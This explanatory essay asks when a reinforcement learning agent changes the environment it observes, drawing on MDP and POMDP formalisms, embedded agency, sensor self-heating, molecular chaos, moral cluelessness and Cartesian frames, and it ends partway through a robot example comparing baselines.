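# When does a reinforcement learning agent change the environment it observes?

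## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Most accounts start with a diagram of two boxes, with an arrow from the agent to the environment for the action and arrows back for the observation and the reward. The diagram puts the agent outside the world it acts on, but a real agent runs on hardware in that world. The hardware draws current and gives off heat, and the agent's sensors touch what they measure. So how can anyone tell whether the agent's presence affects the environment, and whether its observations describe the environment alone?

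The question of whether an agent affects its environment has no useful answer when put so broadly, because any physical device leaks at least a trace of heat, and in an ordinary room most people would not consider that effect worth mentioning. They want to know whether an effect is one they have to account for. Asking that precisely requires some terms, and one small example can introduce most of them.

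### A controller, a thermometer and a heater

A controller has to keep a room at 20 °C. Once a minute it reads a thermometer on the wall and switches an electric heater on or off. The controller is the agent, and its two actions are on and off. The environment is everything outside the agent in the model: the air, the walls, the weather, the thermometer and the heater. The thermometer and heater are included because Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, count a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment. Where to draw the line between agent and environment is a choice, and they treat it as one.

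The state is the set of variables that, together with the action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. For this room, it must include the temperatures of the heating element and the outdoors as well as the air temperature. The element stays hot for some minutes after the controller switches it off, so the temperatures of two rooms at 19 °C will change differently if one has a hot element and the other a cold one. The Markov property is the requirement that the present state and action include all the information from the past that matters for the future. Sutton and Barto describe it as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. If the agent's side effects leave traces that make a difference later, the state must include those traces too, or the model is no longer Markov.

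The observation is the signal the agent receives, here one number from the thermometer. It may reveal only part of the state. For example, a reading of 19 °C doesn't show whether the room is warming up or cooling down. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) uses the term perceptual aliasing for this problem, where one observation can come from several situations that call for different actions. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn what it has observed into actions. The simplest policy for the heater is "on below 20, otherwise off", but a policy may also give each action a probability.

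The reward is a single number at each step. For the heater it could be minus the distance in degrees from 20 °C, less a small charge for electricity. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward *k* steps ahead counts for γ^(*k*−1) of its face value. The value of a state under a given policy is then the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on:

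*v*(*s*) = E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, which the designer chooses, affects how much an agent's choices depend on their later effects. On Murphy's reading, γ = 1 − 1/*T* suits an agent that expects to continue for about *T* steps. With one step a minute, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 minutes, and a reward an hour away counts for about a twentieth of its undiscounted value. Such a controller can warm the walls slowly all afternoon, but the consequences for the evening have little influence on its decisions. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is nearly 17 hours, and the same warming matters a good deal.

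Put together, these parts make a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) and most other texts:

MDP = ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ⟩, with next-state probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

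In an MDP the agent sees the whole state. The partially observable version, the POMDP, is for agents that do not. It adds a set *Z* of possible observations and a function *O* that gives the probability of each, which is where errors and noise in the sensor go:

POMDP = ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ, *Z*, *O*⟩, with observation probabilities *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*)

Control engineers use the same set-up under other names. Their controller is the agent and their plant is the environment.

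*P* takes the action *a* as an input, so in this formalism the agent changes the state by definition, as a working heater controller does. The exception is the degenerate case where *P* is the same whatever the agent does. Sutton and Barto point out that if each action influenced only the immediate reward, an agent could do as well as possible by maximising each reward separately. Reinforcement learning is mostly for problems where actions also affect later states. Asking whether the agent affects the environment is therefore uninformative. A more useful question is which of the agent's effects *P* has to contain and which ones a model may leave out.

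In Murphy's version of the POMDP, the observation depends only on the new state. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, makes it depend on the action as well, which allows for an agent that chooses between sensors. In both versions, the function *O* describes how the state affects the observation, but not how observing affects the state. If a thermometer warms the air while measuring its temperature, the modeller has to notice the warming and include it in *P*.

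### The agent outside the world and the agent inside it

The two-box diagram shows an agent separated from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic; they are also commonly called Cartesian. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version as two separate computing machines, with sensory information passing one way between them and motor output the other. The best-known theoretical model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable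 environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the separation as a single condition, that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy.

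An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on and models. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. In Arbital's example, an agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops receiving signals, rather than receiving a pain signal. The heater controller could also be cut off if it shares a circuit with the heater, since switching the heater on may trip the breaker and cut the controller's power. A modeller can still treat the agent and environment as separate in this case by adding a final state that the process never leaves and that yields no further reward. Similar changes to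 the model can account for many embedded effects, provided someone has anticipated them.

The idea of choice raises a harder difficulty. To say what difference an action makes, one compares it with the other actions the agent could have taken. Alexei can do this because his game gives an output for every input. Emmy's action, however, is itself a fact about her world, and only one action ever happens. Demski and Garrabrant work through the case of an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then the probability of any outcome given that it takes the five is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. A definition of influence that compares actions therefore has to treat the agent as separate from its environment, at least during the comparison.

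Some researchers are trying to drop the separation between agent and environment altogether. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) folds both into a single probability distribution over the whole history, called a "universe". The agent part gives the probabilities of the next action, and the environment part gives those of the next percept. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as an automaton simulated by the environment's own dynamics, and the size of the agent's internal state limits its memory and computing capacity. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair of AIXI, which is to predict the agent's actions with the same machinery as its percepts. They proved that along some sequences of actions the repaired agent's predictor never settles on the right answer, even when the environment just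 copies each action back. They do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence, and a version with normalised probabilities does learn deterministic environments.

Orseau and Ring made an older and more radical proposal. In its extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. A model that leaves nothing out gives its user very little to calculate with, which is a good reason to keep the separated model, as long as one knows where it goes wrong and by how much.

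### Four routes from the agent to the environment

The heater controller can change its environment through its actions, its measurements, its physical presence, and others' responses to its policy.

The most familiar way an agent changes its environment is through its actions. The controller switches the heater on and the room warms up. *P* describes this change, but only in the variables the modeller chose. The heater also dries the air and warms the flat next door, and a state made up only of temperatures in one room includes neither effect.

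The second route is measurement. A common kind of electronic thermometer passes a current through a platinum resistor and works out the temperature from the resistance. The current heats the resistor. Otomański, Pawłowski and Szlachta (2025), in *In Situ Evaluation of the Self-Heating Effect in Resistance Temperature Sensors*, give the resulting error as

Δ*T* = *R*_th × *I*² × *R*

where *I* is the current, *R* the sensor's electrical resistance, and *R*_th its thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which it warms per unit of power. For standard industrial sensors they cite values of *R*_th from 0.003 to 0.25 °C per milliwatt, depending on the design, the mounting and the surrounding medium. A 1,000-ohm sensor at 1 milliampere turns one milliwatt into heat, so it may read as much as a quarter of a degree too high. The same milliwatt ends up in the room, where next to a one-kilowatt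 heater it is one part in a million. As a change to the room it is nothing; as an error in the observation it may be enough to switch the heater at the wrong moment. A smaller current would help, but it makes the resistance harder to read accurately. The international standard for these sensors accordingly does not demand zero self-heating. It asks that the effect stay within 25% of the sensor's stated tolerance, which is a rule about what one may ignore.

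An agent's physical presence also changes its environment, because the agent takes up space, draws power and gives off heat whatever it decides to do. Texas Instruments' *Smart Thermostat Localized Heat Compensation for Ambient Temperature Sensing Reference Design* (2018), a design guide for thermostat makers, lists heat from the device's own electronics as a leading cause of wrong room readings, which make the heating or cooling cycle overshoot and raise bills. A patent application at the European Patent Office, *Temperature Compensation for an Electronic Thermostat* (2024), describes thermostats that give off more heat, and so become less accurate, because they have larger displays and more processing power for uses such as local machine learning. Computing how to control the temperature therefore raises the temperature near the sensor. This need not hurt a controller that learned in place,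 because its steady heat is part of the dynamics it learned. But it does hurt one whose model comes from a room without the device, or one whose heat varies with its workload.

The last route runs through other parties who respond to the policy. Suppose the electricity supplier can read the controller's program, sees that it will heat the room at six every morning, and raises the six o'clock price before the heater has ever run. The policy caused the rise, rather than any single action, so the higher price applies even on a mild morning when the heater stays off. If the supplier had learned from past bills instead, the modeller could add the record of past heating to the state and still use an ordinary MDP. This fix doesn't cover a supplier who reads the program, because *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) takes the action as an input but not the policy that produced it.

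## Why the answer to "does it affect the environment?" is always yes

Nothing the heater controller does has exactly zero effect on the room. Every physical act moves matter or energy, and so changes the forces on other matter. Small differences in the paths of air molecules grow exponentially as the molecules collide, so any act soon changes the microstate of the surrounding air (its complete physical description, down to every particle).

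### How a small push spreads through a gas

The first premise is hard to deny because nothing can shield against gravity, as the physicist Tim Palmer notes in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2024). An agent that moves anything, even the electrons in a chip, changes its gravitational pull on everything else. It also disturbs the electromagnetic field. These disturbances travel outwards at the speed of light and affect everything they reach, as the philosopher Alan Hájek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024).

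For the second premise, picture the molecules as tiny billiard balls. A molecule that arrives at a collision slightly off its path leaves at a slightly different angle. Over the flight to the next collision, the error in angle becomes a larger error in position, and the curved surface of the next molecule turns that into a still larger error in angle. Each collision multiplies the error by about *l*/*R*, where *l* is the distance between collisions and *R* the radius of a molecule. In air *l* is about 10⁻⁷ m and *R* about 10⁻¹⁰ m, so the factor is about 1,000. After *M* collisions the error in direction is

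Δθ_*M* ≈ (*l*/*R*)^*M* × Δθ₁

Palmer, who repeats a calculation by Michael Berry, applies this to a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy, 10²² m away. Its wing has a mass *m* of 10⁻⁵ kg and moves by Δ*r* = 1 cm. This changes the acceleration of an air molecule on Earth by

Δ*a* = 2*Gm*Δ*r*/*r*³

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *r* the distance. The result is about 10⁻⁸³ metres per second squared. Over the nanosecond τ between two collisions, the molecule shifts by roughly τ²Δ*a*, and dividing by *R* gives a first change of angle of about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Since 1,000³⁰ is 10⁹⁰, about 30 collisions are enough to make the molecule's direction completely different. The change in gravity takes some 2.5 million years to arrive, but the rest takes about 30 nanoseconds.

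Palmer adds that a single electron at the edge of the visible universe would need only about 50 collisions. The number rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the disturbance, so a disturbance a thousand times smaller needs only one more collision. The table applies the same formula to other masses and distances, including a relay contact inside the heater controller.

The formula needs correcting because a pull that acts equally on every molecule moves the air as a whole and changes no collisions. Only the difference in pull between molecules one free flight apart affects them, and that difference is about *l*/*r* times the pull itself. The last column includes this correction.

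| What moves | First change of angle (radians) | Collisions needed | Collisions needed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g relay contact, 3 m away, by 1 mm | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 8 | 11 |
| 1 g of matter, 4 light years away, by 1 cm | 2 × 10⁻⁷³ | 24 | 32 |
| Butterfly's wing in Andromeda, by 1 cm | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 30 | 40 |
| Electron at the edge of the visible universe, by the width of an atom | 10⁻¹³⁸ | 46 | 57 |

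In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a small mass by a centimetre, far outside the solar system, would completely change the paths of gas molecules on Earth in less than a second. He concluded that physicists can only treat the motion of a gas statistically.

Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, asks how long a molecule's path stays physically meaningful, given that physicists expect the notion of distance to break down below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m. He estimates that a molecule in a room collides five billion times a second. A typical collision could multiply an error by 300, but some collisions shrink it, so he uses a cautious factor of 10. An uncertainty of 10⁻³⁵ m then becomes visible after 35 collisions, and after 25 the molecule already hits a different molecule than it otherwise would have. Individual paths therefore lose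 their physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds. With the same factor, the Andromeda butterfly needs 90 collisions, or 120 after the correction. That still takes under 25 nanoseconds, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate of growth.

Both calculations treat molecules as classical balls, although molecules obey quantum mechanics. Berry (2001) points out in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* that the quantum motion of an isolated system cannot be chaotic, even where the classical motion is. The air in a room is far from isolated, so this gives little reason to change the answer to "no". The quantum description does mean that "the path the molecule would have taken" is an idealisation, which will matter below.

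### What a picojoule does

If the answer is yes even for an electron at the edge of the universe, it can't help a designer decide what to put in a model. An obvious fix is to ask how much energy the agent adds to its surroundings. For example, an agent might leak one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), which a one-kilowatt heater gives off in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

A cubic metre of air needs about 1,200 joules to warm by one degree, so a picojoule warms it by about 10⁻¹⁵ K. Random heat exchange between the air and the walls typically changes the air's temperature by over 30,000 times as much. The standard formula for these fluctuations is *T*√(*k*/*C*), where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *C* is the heat capacity of the air, and it gives about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K.

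Physicists also work with clouds of atoms that they have trapped and cooled to within a millionth of a degree of absolute zero. The thermal energy of *N* atoms in such a trap is about 3*NkT*, half of it in their motion and half in their position in the trap. For 100,000 atoms at one microkelvin:

3 × 10⁵ × (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × 10⁻⁶ K ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁴ J

A picojoule is about 2 × 10¹¹ times as much. If the atoms absorbed all of it, they would have the energy of a gas at 240,000 K, and the cloud would be destroyed. Light that passed through unabsorbed would do far less harm. So a picojoule may be undetectable against the background or may destroy the thing under study, depending on where it goes and how much is absorbed there.

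The energy in an agent's output signal does not limit the size of its effects either. The signal that closes the heater's relay carries far less energy than the heater then puts into the room.

### Microstates and coarse descriptions

Anyone who calls a picojoule negligible in an ordinary room is thinking about the temperature of the air rather than its molecules. Temperature belongs to a coarse description, one that uses a few variables and that many microstates share. Dekkers and Landsman (2026), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, trace the explicit distinction to a paper of 1877 by Ludwig Boltzmann, one of the founders of statistical physics. His coarse description of a gas, in modern notation, is

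*f*(**z**) = (1/*N*) Σ δ(**z** − **z**_*n*)

where **z**_*n* is the position and velocity of molecule *n*, and δ is a spike at that point. The formula records what share of the molecules is where, and moving how fast, but it doesn't record which molecules they are. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate and leaves *f* as it was. After the distant butterfly flaps, practically every molecule in the room is soon in a different place from where it would have been, yet the share of them moving at 500 metres per second is almost exactly the same.

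A coarse description is only useful for prediction if we can use it to work out what happens next without going back to the molecules. Dekkers and Landsman call coarse variables autonomous if their future depends on the microstate only through their present values. The Markov property is the same condition applied to a state in reinforcement learning. A modeller who describes the room by a few temperatures therefore assumes that they are at least nearly autonomous. The air temperature alone is not autonomous, because its future also depends on whether the heating element is hot or cold.

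The assumption has good support for gases, with limits. Dekkers and Landsman explain autonomy in two toy models, as the number of particles goes to infinity. They also discuss the recent rigorous derivation of Boltzmann's equation, which concerns an average over possible gases rather than each single gas. The equations hold for "typical" microstates, so there can be exceptions.

### Changing what happens and changing the odds

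There is a serious objection to ignoring molecules, which is that some coarse variables are unstable too. Palmer writes that once a distant event has disturbed the molecules of the atmosphere, the large-scale weather becomes uncertain after only a couple of weeks. So if the heater controller switches on today, the outdoor temperature next month may be ten degrees away from what it would have been. The controller has to deal with that difference, because outdoor temperature is part of its state.

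The argument that small disturbances reach the weather goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) quotes his 1969 proposal that, in certain fluids with many scales of motion, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, and reducing the initial error cannot lengthen that time. Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* (2004) explains this with a geometric series. An error in small eddies spoils the forecast of eddies twice the size, and so on to larger scales. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large turns over in about 63% of the time. Starting the error in smaller eddies therefore adds shorter and shorter delays, and the total time is never more than 2.7 times that of the last step.

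A real disturbance may shrink before it grows. *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (2026) followed a small local disturbance in a two-dimensional model of geophysical flow. Its energy first fell, then later grew exponentially. While shrinking, such a disturbance may become so small that thermal noise, the random motion of molecules, matters as much as the disturbance does. Both of the 2026 papers on turbulence conclude that any account of predictability has to include this noise. But thermal noise is present whether or not the controller acts, and it leaves next month's weather uncertain in either case.

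One reply to the objection is that the controller may change which weather occurs without noticeably changing the probability of any kind of weather. Hájek illustrates the difference with a Galton board, an upright board on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs into bins. A breath of air can send one ball into a different bin, but the balls will still pile up in the same bell-shaped heap. Moving the release point to the left moves the whole heap to the left. Influence is a difference that the choice of action makes to the probabilities of later events, so moving the release point has a large influence on where balls land and the breath has almost none.

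In a chaotic system, a small action can change the outcome completely while hardly changing the probabilities. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at every step and any whole-number part is dropped. If an agent's action adds a billionth to the starting number, then after about 30 steps the result bears no resemblance to what it would have been. But suppose the agent knows the starting number only to within a thousandth, with every value in that range equally likely. After ten steps, its forecast covers the whole interval almost evenly, whether or not it acted. The action initially shifts the probability of any event by at most a millionth, the ratio of a billionth to a thousandth. This difference can never grow, because the same rule then updates the forecasts with and without the action, and applying the same rule to two probability distributions can't make them easier to tell apart.

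Saying that an action changed the outcome also assumes that one particular outcome would have happened without it, which may not be true. Hájek considers someone who helped an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. He holds that it isn't true that the next coin toss at the pub would have landed heads if she had gone, nor that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way. Likewise, if the motion of molecules is fundamentally random, as Givental maintains, there is no single path that a molecule would have followed, and no single weather that would have occurred, without the controller. The chance of heads given a trip to the pub is still one half even if she never goes, so it makes sense to compare probabilities even where it may not make sense to compare outcomes.

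On this reading, the weather can remain an exogenous variable in the controller's model, provided that "exogenous" means the agent's actions don't affect the weather's probabilities. But the reply depends on what the agent knows and how precisely it can act. If it knew the starting number in the doubling example exactly, it could choose the result by adding a billionth. Hájek argues that people are far too clumsy for this, since nobody can decide to enter a pub at 17 milliseconds past the second rather than 18. Machines can time their actions more precisely, but they still lack the knowledge, and for air molecules Palmer gives a reason why they always will. The path of a molecule after 100 collisions depends on the motion of electrons in whatever computer is predicting it. An embedded agent's computer is part of the environment, so its program would have to include a representation of its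 own computation.

### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

Even a shift of one part in a million could matter if the stakes were high enough, and trivial acts may have enormous consequences. Moral philosophers debate this problem under the name "cluelessness". In 2000 James Lenman argued that consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, cannot guide people because they can foresee so few of those consequences. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The stop delays other people by a few seconds, and before long one couple conceives a different child from the one they would have had. Everything this child does, in place of what the other would have done, is an effect of the stop, and these effects may easily outweigh the help.

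Such effects don't fade over time, because the number of people they touch grows from one generation to the next. Good and bad effects don't simply cancel either, which Greaves argues using the theory of random walks. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth plus one or minus one, their sum will on average be about 80 away from zero. This distance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident which of two acts will turn out better.

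What can cancel is the expected value. Suppose that one act might lead to a good outcome *G* and the other to a bad outcome *B*. If there is no reason to favour this story over its mirror image, in which the acts change places, both deserve the same probability *p*. The contribution to the difference in expected value between the acts is then

*p*[*v*(*G*) − *v*(*B*)] + *p*[*v*(*B*) − *v*(*G*)] = 0

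where *v* is the value of an outcome. This also answers the worry about high stakes, because *v*(*G*) and *v*(*B*) can be as far apart as one likes.

The doubtful step is giving both stories the same probability. It relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects this principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If a book's colour is unknown, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while listing *n* colours gives it one in *n*. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. If moving a hand to the left might set off a hurricane, so might keeping it still, and each story has an exact counterpart that is just as plausible.

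Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence but argues that practical rationality cannot do without it. Hájek is sceptical of Greaves's use of the principle even in simple cases. He would rather rely on objective chances, which are often stable enough for someone to know which of two acts has the better expected result without knowing what either will lead to. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) also answers Lenman with statistics, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. The statistical approach is more attractive for a machine that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times, because its designer can at least check a chance against recorded frequencies but has no way to check a judgement of indifference.

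Cancellation fails when an act has systematic effects and the arguments about them conflict. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Its evaluators count the malaria deaths that the nets prevent among children under five. The nets also change the size of the population, and perhaps later birth rates, and these effects on other people may in total be much larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. In simple cases, by contrast, the two stories mirror each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves can draw this line between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

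The distinction is easier to see with a physical agent. The air that the heater stirs may move a storm from Tuesday to Friday, but there is no reason to expect more storms with the heater on than with it off. If the electricity comes from a gas-fired power station, however, switching the heater on also adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which shifts the probabilities of future weather in a known direction. The shift from one heater is minute, but the shifts from millions of heaters add up instead of cancelling. Greaves counts such an effect as foreseeable, however unlikely it is, because the act changes its probability in a definite way.

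Cases are harder when the direction of the effect is unknown. A manufacturer that installs the same controller in a million homes may worsen the morning peak in demand, or may prompt suppliers to offer cheaper power at night, which would flatten the peak. Greaves suggests representing such uncertainty by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. In a case of real cluelessness, which act has the higher expected value depends on which distribution in the set is used. The claim that the agent's predictions are unchanged then fails, because it assumes a single prediction to begin with.

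### When the answer is no

A "no" can be just as uninformative as a "yes", because it only covers the variables that somebody measured. Suppose a landlord replaces the electric heater with a gas burner that has no flue, and the controller still keeps the room at 20 °C. Anyone who compares only the temperature records will conclude that the change had no effect on the room, even though carbon monoxide may be building up.

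The same can happen with a measured variable if the record contains only its average. A controller that keeps a room at 17 °C for half the day and 23 °C for the other half produces the same daily mean as one that keeps it at 20 °C, but the people in the room would notice the difference.

The effects that the bednet calculation omits may be large. It would give the same score to two programmes that prevented the same number of deaths among young children, whatever else they did. One of them might weaken the public health service by letting the government leave the work to outsiders, a worry that Greaves attributes to Emily Clough. More data on child deaths would make the score more precise but would not measure the effect on the health service. With enough data, a statistical test will find almost any effect, however slight, but only on the variables it covers. A useful question therefore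 has to specify the variables, a baseline for comparison and the size at which an effect would change a decision.

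## What counts as the agent, and what its presence is compared with

The claim that an agent changes its environment is true or false only once we have chosen a boundary and a baseline. The boundary separates the agent from the environment. The baseline is the alternative course of events against which we measure the agent's effect.

### Where the agent ends

Whether the agent changes its environment can depend on where we draw the boundary between them. When the agent reads the thermometer on the wall, the measuring current may warm the resistor by a quarter of a degree. This warming is a change to the environment if the thermometer belongs to it. If the thermometer belongs to the agent instead, the same warming is internal, like the heat inside the controller's processor, and only the heat that leaks into the air counts as an effect.

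Where the thermometer is placed also determines where the error occurs. If the thermometer is outside the agent, the agent gets a correct reading of a resistor that it has warmed. If the thermometer is part of the agent, the environment supplies the true air temperature and the agent misreads it. An engineer would subtract the same quarter of a degree to correct the reading in both cases.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether something is an agent depends on choices like this one. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. It contains a boundary, a set of causal variables for judging whether the system is the source of its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick,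 which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A thermostat's boundary can also be drawn in several ways, and even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could be said to have the goal of doing so.

On this view, moving the boundary produces a different agent. Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave open which principle should select a frame. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to use the description that is most useful for predicting or explaining the system. Most of this matters less for effects than for agency, because a rock rolling downhill affects whatever it hits whether or not anyone thinks it has a goal. But defining an effect still requires a boundary and a list of variables.

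Moving the boundary between agent and environment need not change what the agent does. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from screen images, which a pre-processing step first shrinks. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. This choice changes the states and the function that gives the best achievable reward from each state and action, but many learning algorithms behave identically either way.

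His smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single available action, which pays 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner can only predict 0.5 for both. If A and B count as separate states, the prediction is wrong every time. But suppose the learner's input doesn't distinguish A from B, and one counts whatever merges them as part of the environment. The learner then faces one state that pays 1 half the time, and a predicted average of 0.5 is exactly right. With unlimited data, a standard guarantee for the learner's expected reward *v* is

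*v* ≥ *v*\* − 2√(*C* × ε)

where *v*\* is the best achievable value, ε is the mean squared error of the best available prediction, and *C* is 1 in this example. With one merged state, the guarantee is 0.5. With two states it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than the lowest possible reward and so promises nothing. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one action. Even the randomness depends on the boundary, because the reward is certain given A or B and a coin toss once they merge.

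Jiang responds by rebuilding the analysis on quantities that stay the same wherever one draws the line between agent and environment. Claims about effects can be stated in the same way. Whether "The agent disturbs its environment by measuring it" is true depends on whether the thermometer counts as part of the agent or the environment, but "The current warms the resistor by a quarter of a degree, and the heater comes on late as a result" has the same truth value in either case.

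### Moving the boundary with mathematics

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, turn the boundary into a mathematical object. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment, and consists of three things:

*C* = (*A*, *E*, ·), with · : *A* × *E* → *W*

*A* is the set of options among which the agent can freely choose, *E* is the set of states the environment may be in, and the dot is a function that gives the possible world in *W* resulting from each pair. A frame can be written as a table with one row for each option. Suppose the controller can measure with a weak current, which hardly warms the thermometer, or with a strong one, which adds 0.25 degrees, and suppose each possible world is simply a reading:

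| | Air at 19.5 °C | Air at 19.9 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak current | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Strong current | 19.75 | 20.15 |

The rows differ, so the choice of current makes a difference. But if the worlds only record whether the reading is below 20, both entries in the left-hand column become "below". In a room where the air is always at 19.5 °C, the two rows would then be identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical rows as the same act. They describe the loss of detail as a function *p* that maps each fine-grained world to a coarser one. Mapping the microstate of a room to a coarse description is one such function.

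Frames also give a strict meaning to "observe". According to Rohin Shah's summary in his *Alignment Newsletter*, an agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. The environment alone must therefore fully determine the property. In the table, the property "the reading is below 20" fails this test. When the air is at 19.9 °C, no option follows the rule "strong current if the reading is below 20, otherwise weak". The strong current gives a reading of 20.15, for which the rule requires the weak current, and the weak current gives 19.9, for which it requires the strong one.

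The remedy is to move the boundary between agent and environment through an operation called externalisation, which takes a choice away from the agent and gives it to the environment. Once the choice of current belongs to the environment, the agent can base its decisions about the heater on the reading. In Shah's summary, the passage of time works the same way. In chess, White can't base her first move on Black's reply to it, but once that move counts as part of the environment, the reply is observable for the rest of her decisions. Likewise, the controller can use a reading to decide what to do after measuring, but not how to measure.

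The reverse operation, internalisation, assigns a property to the agent, but it doesn't always undo externalisation. Rain is already part of the environment, so externalising it changes nothing, but internalising it afterwards produces an agent that controls the weather. Externalising a property and then internalising it may thus give the agent powers it never had. The framework doesn't prevent this because it starts by assuming that the agent is free to choose. Shah notes that, for this reason, the framework does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

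### Agent and environment in one system

Two recent formal models start with a single system and specify what a boundary inside it must satisfy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A block of cells and the ring of cells around it determine the block's colours one step later. Predicting them two steps ahead requires a ring two cells wide.

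The paper proves that if the ring surrounding an agent in such a system consists of exactly the agent's inputs, then everything outside behaves like a POMDP from the agent's side. The proof doesn't cover an agent that the world can affect in other ways. For example, a hot room might affect the controller by slowing down its processor, as well as through the thermometer. The modeller can make the proof apply by counting the processor's temperature as another input, or by treating the processor as part of the environment. So the modeller has some choice about where to draw the boundary, but once the inputs are fixed, the physics of the system rules out some options.

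Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, compare three predictive models of the same agent-environment interaction. An environment model predicts observations given any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions given any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment actually produce together. It takes no input because nothing outside the combined system supplies one.

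One example is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, with a noisy reading at every step. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other holds it. An environment model has to allow for any number of holds in a row. Each hold adds another reading of the same bit, so the model needs infinitely many states to cover every degree of confidence about it. But the controller never holds more than twice before resetting, so a joint model of the controller and environment needs only finitely many states.

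The smaller model provides less information about influence because it describes what this controller and this bit do together and gives no prediction for a third hold, which never happens. Similarly, if the heater controller never heats above 20 °C, even a perfect log of it cannot alone show what the heater would do at 22 °C. To find out what difference an action makes, one must compare what happened with something that did not happen.

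### Four comparisons for one parked robot

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot is parked in a corridor for an hour, and a nurse takes 22 seconds to walk the length of the corridor while it is there. Whether the robot slows her down depends on the baseline we compare that time with.

| Baseline | Nurse's walk under the baseline | Effect of the parked robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 20 s | 2 s slower |
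| Robot present but idle | 22 s | None |
| Robot driving at random | 30 s | 8 s faster |
| Robot following its usual policy, which includes opening the fire door for people | 17 s | 5 s slower |

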